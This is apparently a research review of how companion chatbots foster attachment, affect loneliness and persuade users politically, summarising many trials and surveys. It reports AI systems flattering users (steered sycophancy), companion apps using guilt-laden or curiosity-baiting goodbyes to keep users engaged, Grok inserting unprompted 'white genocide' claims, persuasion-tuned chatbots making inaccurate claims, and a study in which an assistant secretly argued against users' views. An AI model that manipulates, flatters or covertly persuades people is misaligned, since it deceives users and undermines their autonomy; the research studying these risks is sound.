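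In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings of *λ*. As *λ* rose, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking and remained about as coherent. Steering also raised the model's score on a standard sycophancy test, from 37% at *λ* = −1.5 to 89% at *λ* = 1.5. The trial used a somewhat narrower range of *λ*, but its more relationship-seeking versions were probably still more sycophantic, and the trial cannot show how much of their effect came from sycophancy.

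### What four weeks of conversation did

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment every Friday on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" as a measure of separation distress. Perceived understanding covered feeling connected to the chatbot and understood by it. Reliance meant acting on its advice or wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions.

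The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy. The table gives the average effect of each assignment, in points.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding chatbot | Emotional topics rather than UK policy |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | +3.5 |
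| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

Warmth therefore causes attachment, but the effects are modest. The first column compares all the positive settings with all the negative ones, which made the chatbot colder than normal, so the figures do not measure how much more attachment a warm companion causes than an ordinary assistant. Even after four weeks with the warmer versions, participants on average saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend.

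Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking setting of *λ* = 0.5. It was lower at *λ* = 1, where the model displayed more emotion and made more claims about its life, which participants may have found off-putting. The study also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased. The median 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already closer to the peak than to either extreme.

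Giving the chatbot a memory had surprisingly little effect. In half the conversations, it received summaries of what the participant had said before, and most participants in those conversations noticed. Memory made participants see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, but made no difference to most other measures. One reason may be that warm versions seemed to remember people even without a memory. Four weeks of short chats may also be too little for a shared history to matter much.

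Over the month, participants' enjoyment fell while their attachment grew. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to it, compared with 28% of those who had a single session.

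The paper interprets this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", which psychologists associate with addiction. It reports that separation distress rose while enjoyment fell in 23% of participants. If both trends were random and unrelated, about a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance, so the difference between the assigned groups is better evidence. For every 20 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern.

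The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood during conversations by about 3 points more than the others did, but this advantage shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined), with an estimate of −0.02 standard deviations, or on social health (loneliness and social contact combined), with an estimate of 0.05. Both estimates were precise enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely.

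### Feelings and policy debates

Half the participants spent the month discussing political topics such as NHS reform and environmental regulation. They relied on the chatbot less than those who discussed their feelings, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last. But they were almost as sad as the other group when the week's conversations ended. People can apparently become attached to a chatbot even if they discuss politics with it rather than confide in it.

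Talking about feelings did not make people feel better either. After a month, people assigned to discuss emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. The policy group had better emotional health than people who had a single session, while the emotional group had about the same. This suggests that emotional conversations did no direct harm, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or many.

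The trial also measured political attitudes. Participants who discussed policy rated their support for a statement before and after each conversation, and the chatbot was instructed to argue for the statement. The paper leaves the results of these debates, and of separate tasks on moral dilemmas and charitable giving, to another publication. It therefore shows that a chatbot's manner can produce attachment, but not that attachment changes opinions.

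### Whether isolated people attach more

Isolated people might become more attached to any chatbot, or a chatbot's warm manner might increase their attachment more than it does other people's. Kirk and colleagues looked for both effects, using a score for participants' social health before the trial. This score combines loneliness with isolation, so it cannot separate their effects.

People whose social health was one standard deviation worse found the chatbot 2.9 points less engaging, but by the end they were 3.2 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. This fits the claim that such people are drawn to chatbots, although the question was about AI in general rather than attachment to the chatbot they had been using.

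Other traits were more closely tied to attachment. Separation distress was 11.4 points higher among heavy AI users than among people who had rarely or never used AI, and 6.4 points higher among religious participants than among secular ones. The paper reports no such difference for people with poor social health. People who liked the idea of warm, sociable AI before the trial showed some of the largest differences, often more than 15 points.

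The trial also found no sign that companionship affected some groups more than others. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether participants' characteristics changed the effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot combined with emotional topics, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Such tests can miss small differences, and few people in a general sample are severely isolated. Still, a strong version of premise 2 predicts differences between groups that this large trial did not find.

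Surveys of people who already use companions provide better evidence that lonely people are drawn to them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study of students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, a much higher rate than in comparable student populations. A 12-month study by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn in four countries, described in the first chapter, supports the same conclusion. Because it followed people over time, the link it found between loneliness and chatbot use is harder to explain as an effect of the chatbots.

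Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring isolation by asking 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI how many friends and relatives they were close to. Those with smaller networks were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. The coefficient was −0.03, which seems to mean that people one standard deviation lower in network size were about 3 percentage points more likely to give this answer. Overall, 12% of respondents gave it. People with smaller networks also disclosed more to their chatbots.

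The link did not appear on other measures. Network size did not predict how intensively people used chatbots, and single people used them less intensively than people with partners. Among the 237 users who donated their chat histories, network size did not predict what share of conversations involved companionship, though this sample may have been too small to detect a modest link.

Users' stated motives may be misleading. Although only 12% gave companionship as their main reason, 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Someone with a full social life may download Character.AI to play a detective story and grow fond of the detective character. If this is common, people who have plenty of company also become attached to chatbots.

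Auren Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found support for that possibility in a survey of 404 regular companion users. They sorted the users into seven types, ranging from socially fulfilled people who depended on their chatbot to lonely people who used theirs moderately. The amount of chatbot use was not directly related to loneliness. Dependence and loneliness can therefore occur separately, so a company that looked only for lonely users would miss some of its most attached ones.

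MIT researchers also worked with OpenAI on a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who tended more to become emotionally attached were lonelier at the end, and people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. These traits differ from isolation, since a person with many friends can also become attached easily and trust readily.

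In that trial, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with lower emotional dependence. In the British study, by contrast, emotional topics increased reliance. The two studies used different measures and comparison groups, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to claim that confiding in a chatbot always deepens dependence.

The evidence supports the first half of premise 2 better than the second. Lonely people, and to a smaller extent people with few close ties, are more likely to use chatbots for company. Among users, existing habits and attitudes seem to predict attachment better than isolation does.

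### Relief from loneliness

Many users would object to treating attachment as a symptom, since the chatbot may simply be helping them. Some experiments support this view. In *AI companions reduce loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching online videos. Participants who used a companion daily for a week also felt less lonely after each conversation. The best explanation was that the chatbot made people feel heard.

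Relief of this kind is worth having even if it is brief. A widow who feels better for an hour each evening has gained something, even if her score on a loneliness questionnaire is the same at the end of the month. This relief could also explain why lonely people return to companion chatbots even when nothing compels or tricks them into doing so.

Longer trials have mostly found neither the benefits enthusiasts hope for nor the harms critics expect. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the companion.

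The same trial gives some support to premise 2. Participants who more strongly desired social connection were more likely to see human qualities in the chatbot, and those who did so reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. But wanting connection is closer to loneliness than to isolation, and 183 people are too few to detect small effects reliably.

In the Character.AI survey, people who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had wellbeing about half a standard deviation lower than other users, but intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, a news article about the study, reports that users with small networks felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots. The survey cannot show that change because it collected answers only once, and unhappy people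 may be more likely to look for company.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up with Character.AI users after about a year. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier levels of each. Attachment could therefore develop from habitual use. Heavier social use at the follow-up was also associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing.

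These links were weak. The estimated effect of chatbot use on wellbeing through reduced contact was about 0.02 standard deviations. Only the second survey measured in-person contact, and just 439 of the original 1,182 people answered it. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether chatbot use led people to see less of their friends or resulted from it.

### Whether AI use reduces human contact

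An experiment that takes AI away can test whether AI use contributes to loneliness, rather than only resulting from it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices.

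Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI than in the one-day group. These participants also had more in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt they had more social support. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.16 standard deviations). Their mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

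Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. AI use may therefore reduce human contact even among people who aren't looking for a friend, because it removes small reasons to talk to others. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how much time they spent using it each day.

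This complicates premise 2, which treats isolation as something that precedes chatbot use. If AI use also makes people slightly more isolated, a survey that finds isolated people among heavy users is partly measuring an effect of that use. A user might turn to a chatbot because she is lonely, see a little less of other people as a result, and then have more reason to turn to it.

The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with under $6 for the others. Someone paid to give up AI may make an effort to see friends, or may notice more when they do. 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

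It is also unclear whether the findings apply to companion users. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those most attached to it. Someone who uses AI for help with emails may be able to ask a colleague instead for a fortnight, but someone whose only companion is a chatbot may have nobody else to talk to and could easily end the fortnight lonelier.

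## Whether attachment makes a source more persuasive

Many people love a parent but ignore what that parent says about politics. Users could likewise be attached to a companion chatbot without changing their opinions, so premise 3, that attachment to a source makes it more persuasive, needs its own evidence. Attachment could make a source more persuasive in several ways, and each would produce different results in an experiment.

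### How attachment could persuade

The simplest explanation is trust. Most people can't check a claim about the cost of a flood barrier, so they judge whoever makes it, and they may be more willing to believe someone they are fond of. But believing that a source knows its subject (competence trust) is different from feeling safe relying on it (emotional trust). A woman may trust her companion chatbot with the story of her divorce and still doubt that it understands pensions. If people trusted a chatbot more because of its manner but were no more persuaded by it, that would count against this explanation.

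Attachment could also reduce counter-arguing. People often look for objections when they hear an argument from a stranger, and they may do this less with a friend because they don't expect a sales pitch. If so, attachment should help weak arguments most, since strong ones survive scrutiny. To test this, researchers could ask people to list their thoughts after each argument. If attached users came up with as many objections as everyone else, reduced counter-arguing could not explain the companion's influence.

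Someone who fears losing a bond with a source may tell it they agree without necessarily believing what it says. If users' opinions shifted just as far when they knew the companion would never learn those opinions, fear would not be the cause. Users value companions for their tolerance, so a companion would have to make disagreement feel risky before this fear could affect them.

Finally, people adopt the views of those they identify with, as a teenager may take up an older cousin's politics along with his taste in music. Because the argument hardly matters in such cases, a bare statement of opinion should work nearly as well as a reasoned case. If attached users changed their views only when the companion gave reasons, identification would be a poor explanation. A companion that mirrors its user's opinions also can't change them in this way, because it has no separate opinions for the user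 to adopt.

### Television characters and influencers

In 2005, the communication researchers Edward Schiappa, Peter Gregg and Dean Hewes proposed that getting to know members of a minority on screen can reduce prejudice much as meeting them can, which they called the parasocial contact hypothesis. In their studies, students who watched television programmes with gay characters became less prejudiced against gay men. The programmes changed how viewers saw the group a character belongs to, but a viewer can warm to gay men without adopting any character's opinions about tax, so the finding supports premise 3 only indirectly.

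The best evidence on political opinions comes from the 2024 American election. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged some participants to follow five progressive-minded creators. One group was encouraged to follow political commentators, and another to follow creators who mostly posted about other things but occasionally mentioned policy. Comparison groups followed creators who avoided politics, received policy messages by text and email, or got nothing. To get people to watch, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine fortnightly quizzes on the creators' non-political content.

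Participants who took the quizzes watched about 11 to 15 videos by each creator. By election time, those following either kind of progressive creator were about 0.1 standard deviations further left on policy than those following non-political creators. Part of this gap came from the non-political group moving to the right, probably because it was spending more time on social media while right-leaning content was doing well. In January, when choosing where to donate, the progressive creators' followers still favoured liberal causes by around 10 percentage points more, but they were no more likely to vote or protest.

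Some results suggest that attachment made creators more persuasive. The mostly apolitical creators posted a quarter as much political content as the commentators but shifted policy views about as much, and their followers rated them as more trustworthy. Similar messages sent by text and email generally had smaller effects. Creators were also most persuasive to the participants who felt most connected to them and trusted them most.

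However, the researchers could not randomly assign anyone to feel connected. Participants did not follow these creators before the study, so any connection must have formed after they began watching. Some may have warmed to a creator because they found her views on housing convincing. The text messages also demanded less attention than the videos, so the lack of a familiar face was not the only difference between them.

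Other findings are mixed. Chmel and colleagues cite a month-long field experiment among college students that found no change in attitudes. *Parasocial relations can enhance social media influencers’ persuasive power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2022) describes research in which parasocial bonds made influencers more persuasive by increasing their credibility, as the trust explanation predicts. But PsyPost's *Parasocial interactions with Trump are associated with negative attitudes towards him* reports the opposite pattern for one politician, possibly because people can be deeply involved with a figure they dislike.

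### Warm and tailored chatbots

Researchers can change a chatbot's manner while keeping its argument the same. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, did this with 407 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional city planning flood barriers and about experts who wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. For some participants the assistant was warm, meaning it praised their questions and used emojis. For some it explained its points in terms of their job or hobbies. Everyone rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

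Warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone, reducing the shift away from the experts by about 7 points compared with the plain version. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature, alone or combined, detectably affected what people decided. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

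The two kinds of trust had opposite associations with persuasion. Participants who thought the assistant competent moved further from the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust moved less far, after the researchers accounted for the other kind. If the same holds for companions, users' affection for a companion would not by itself make it persuasive about flood budgets. But participants rated their trust after the conversation, so the ratings may partly reflect how convincing they had found the assistant. Warmth also failed to raise either kind of trust, so the experiment could not show what happens when warmth does raise trust. The warm assistant offered praise and emojis, but participants had no existing friendship with it.

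Warmth from an unfamiliar chatbot may put people off. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) showed simulated conversations to 628 Americans and later to 3,646 people in four countries. Readers liked and trusted the chatbot less when it behaved like a companion, for example by validating the user's feelings or claiming emotions of its own. But they were judging conversations they had not taken part in, and a user may like affectionate language that sounds false to an onlooker.

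A chatbot's manner may change how people feel about it without changing their behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises experiments in which chatbots talked to people about giving to charity. Changes in the chatbots' emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), for instance, people trusted a pessimistic chatbot slightly less than an optimistic one. But the changes had no consistent effect on donations. This counts against the trust explanation, although giving money is a bigger step than changing an opinion.

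A chatbot can also persuade people without making them like it more. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants talked to one chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgements and another that did not. The persuading chatbot changed their judgements, but participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing.

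### Closeness over five days

These encounters were short, and a bond takes time to form. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that kept no information about them, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

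Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, equally in all three groups, and they also became more willing to take its advice. But on the first day, they were less willing to follow the two personalised versions than the plain one, by 0.35 standard deviations for the version with memory and 0.41 for the version with the profile. The version with memory had no stored information yet, so its instructions for personalising answers may have made people less willing to follow it.

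Closeness and willingness to take advice rose together, as premise 3 predicts. But participants also found the chatbot more competent and more useful each day, and either change could have made them more willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues make no causal claim about closeness. To test one, they would have needed versions of the chatbot that differed in how close people felt to them, but personalising the chatbot did not change how close people felt.

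At the end of the week, the chatbot suggested alternative uses for a household item, some of them impossible. Participants whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions than the plain group did (by 0.17 standard deviations) but no more of the impossible ones. The second result is slight evidence against the idea that personalization reduces counter-arguing. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted a chatbot's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

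Another of the study's results may matter more for isolated people. After the five days, participants who used the plain version or the version with memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If the same happened with political questions, a companion could gain influence because its user consulted fewer people, even if attachment did not make its arguments more persuasive.

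*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of people leaving AI companions, describes a user whose companion told her that backing away from difficulties was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. Because the companion had taken her side, her story does not show whether she would have accepted its judgement when it disagreed with her.

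### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes the audit of companion apps' goodbyes mentioned in the previous chapter. Simulated users said goodbye 1,200 times. Five of the six apps used emotional tactics, in 37% of their replies on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none. The users had exchanged only four messages with each companion before leaving, so the tactics did not depend on a long relationship.

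The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They could then leave or keep chatting. The table shows what happened after different replies.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
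| Pretends to grab their arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that they are leaving without answering | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for them and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing, and anger helped explain why they sent extra messages. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. The replies that played most directly on the bond were among the least effective. This is evidence against the idea that people stayed because they feared losing the bond, at least in a first conversation, when they have hardly formed one. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. This suggests that the tactic works without attachment, but a ten-minute difference is little evidence of how people would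 respond after two years.

When 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, those who saw the companion plead with or grab the user were much more inclined to stop using such an app than those who saw a neutral reply. Promising one more thing had no such effect, so companies have more reason to keep using that tactic.

A chatbot can prolong a chat without changing the user's political views. Users who stay longer have not agreed to anything, and they may spend the time objecting. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they meant to leave. The tactics had delayed these users without changing their minds about leaving. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) similarly found that the effects of AI conversations on political attitudes were uncorrelated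 with their effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, so a tactic that changes one may have little effect on the other.

Longer conversations could still expose users to more talk about politics. If a companion's goodbyes added 80 seconds every day, its user would spend about eight more hours a year talking to it.

### The missing direct test

A direct test of the whole argument would combine a companion chatbot, socially isolated users and a political outcome. No known study includes all three, though some include two.

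*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) comes closest to testing this question on political views. Its 3,160 participants first spent four weeks using a chatbot platform built for the study, which gave them time to grow familiar with it and trust it. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some participants whose chatbot had never done this had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

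The secret campaign should have achieved more if familiarity made a chatbot's quiet suggestions powerful. However, the chatbot was not a companion, and the researchers did not specifically seek out isolated people. The open conversations also can't show how much familiarity helped, because all the participants in them had already used the platform for weeks. Measuring that would require a group meeting the chatbot for the first time.

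*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, most of them lonely. Thirty reported, without being asked about it, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. If they were right about the cause, a companion chatbot can affect lonely people in matters far more serious than how they vote. But the survey did not cover their politics, and relieving despair need not involve persuasion.

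The British trial by Kirk and colleagues may come nearer to a full test once its results on political attitudes appear.

### One argument from three sources

A thought experiment can show what a direct test should look for. A city is voting on a charge for driving into the centre. Ruth is lonely and has few people to talk to, while Sam sees friends and family most days. Both have used a companion chatbot for two years and are equally attached to it. They encounter the same argument, that the charge would make the buses faster, in a search result, from a chatbot they have never used, or from their companion.

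Any difference in persuasiveness between the search result and the new chatbot would come from conversation rather than attachment. Premise 3 is about the companion's advantage over the new chatbot, and each mechanism implies its own prediction about that advantage.

| Mechanism | Ruth, who is lonely | Sam, who is well connected |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A large advantage if she thinks the companion competent and is wary of other sources | A smaller advantage, because he trusts other sources too |
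| Less counter-arguing | An advantage that lasts, because few people raise the objections she missed | The same advantage at first, fading as friends object |
| Fear of losing the bond | She tells the companion she agrees but may vote against the charge | Little effect, because he has other company |
| Identification | A large advantage, even if the companion gives no reasons | A smaller advantage, because he also identifies with friends and family |

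Some of these predictions depend more on isolation than on loneliness. If Ruth had talkative flatmates and still felt lonely, they could raise the objections she missed. Devotion to a church or party could keep her opinions as stable as Sam's friends keep his.

Suppose the new chatbot raises support for the charge by 5 points out of 100 in both people like Ruth and people like Sam. If the companion also raises it by 5 in both groups, attachment adds nothing and premise 3 is false. If the companion raises it by 8 in both, premise 3 is true, but lonely users are at greater risk only if they also become more attached, as premise 2 claims. If the companion raises it by 8 among people like Ruth and 6 among people like Sam, the same attachment gives a companion more influence over lonely people.

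## Political persuasion by chatbots and how often it can happen

Ruth's companion can change her mind about the driving charge only if one of them brings it up. Testing premise 4, that political content reaches users in these conversations, therefore involves counting how often politics comes up. That count is of little use without a measure of how far people's views move when it does. Most research has measured only the change in views, by paying people to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them.

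### What one conversation can do

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's side than the control group.

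The researchers also varied the chatbot to find out what made it more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending whichever draft reply a second model rates most persuasive (downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
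| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Personalizing the arguments | 0.4 |

The third change added a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the user saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or the developer of a little-known app could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's model or its safeguards.

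Personalization added the least to persuasion, although it is what many people fear most from a chatbot that knows its user. The models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some versions also used details such as age, gender and party. No version added more than one point. The experiments did not test the more personal knowledge a companion may have, such as that its user lost his job in March and blames his manager.

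The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens without judging and swaps personal experiences with a voter, was one of the strategies that did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. It is probably the closest of the eight strategies to how a companion talks, though participants had only just met the chatbot.

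Chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or roughly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one for the average chatbot in the study.

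The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors could still matter more to Ruth than to Sam, because Sam might repeat one to a friend who knows it is wrong.

Votes for well-known candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The change was larger among people who had opposed the candidate, and larger when the model discussed policy instead of personality. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs,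 the shift was more than 10 points.

Lin and colleagues repeated the candidate experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less. Across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all were told to stick to facts. Nature Asia's summary notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Users of a companion chatbot with a hidden sponsor would not know this.

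Newer models are no less persuasive than older ones. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested how well seven models persuaded 19,145 Americans on the minimum wage and on college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so their figures can't be compared with those given in points of agreement. In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised support for the lower tuition rates by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had an advantage, because the video lasted a minute at most and a typical chatbot wrote about 600 words.

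In the second experiment, the persuasive effect ranged from 12 percentage points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have since replaced these models. Telling a model to use information made Claude somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11, so the advice to include many facts may work only for some models.

Chen and colleagues also found that people changed their views less in conversations where the chatbot challenged or rebutted them. A companion that avoids quarrels might therefore be more persuasive. But the causation could also run the other way, since a chatbot has more to rebut when the other person keeps disagreeing.

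*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions.

### How often people talk politics with chatbots

Researchers arranged the political conversations in all these experiments. Outside a study, someone has to start one, and records from general-purpose assistants show that this seldom happens.

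Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. Among American users, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. At those rates, a person who has ten conversations a week would touch on politics about 30 times a year, discuss elections two or three times a year, and ask how to vote about once in 19 years.

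Elections raise these rates sharply but briefly. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compared states before and during their spring primaries and estimated that a primary raised the political share by about 20%. Its baseline was low, at half a percent, because it counted only conversations that were mainly about politics. Only 3% of these conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

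Most people who raise politics with a chatbot want help with a task. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. People asked for information or an explanation in nearly two thirds of the political messages, and stated an opinion or argued in 9%. These collections are not a representative sample, since they include conversations that users chose to share publicly.

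Zu also found that politics appears more often in longer conversations, which could matter for companion chatbots. In the largest collection, 2.6% of conversations with one user message were political, compared with 12.4% of those with 11 or more. But a longer conversation has more chances to contain a political message. If each message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, about 25% of conversations with 11 messages would contain one. The real figure is about half that, so long conversations do not seem to drift towards politics. This calculation is rough because messages in the same conversation usually share a topic.

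Although requests for advice are rare, the people who make them may be easy to influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who could not decide between two candidates for mayor and wanted to stop a Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. The Massachusetts result suggests that opinions on ballot measures also shift the most. Chatbots could therefore have considerable influence on an obscure ballot measure even if their influence on a presidential race is negligible.

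### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot could also bring up politics unprompted. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on other subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. The claims reached people who had shown no interest in South Africa, but they were so conspicuous that they made the news. Anyone trying to influence users secretly would have to be much less obvious.

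Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the experiment described in the previous chapter. They built an assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used AI could import a file of their preferences from their old chatbot. For the first four weeks, participants earned money for tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

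The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant, as did 632 others who were to have one openly persuasive conversation at the end. For the remaining 1,422, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. For example, an opponent of basic income who asked about losing work to automation might read, after the practical advice, that a basic income would make the loss easier to bear.

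Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give persuasion a good chance, since few Americans have firm views on it and everyday questions about jobs and money offer openings to raise it. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned at least once, and the assistant had raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

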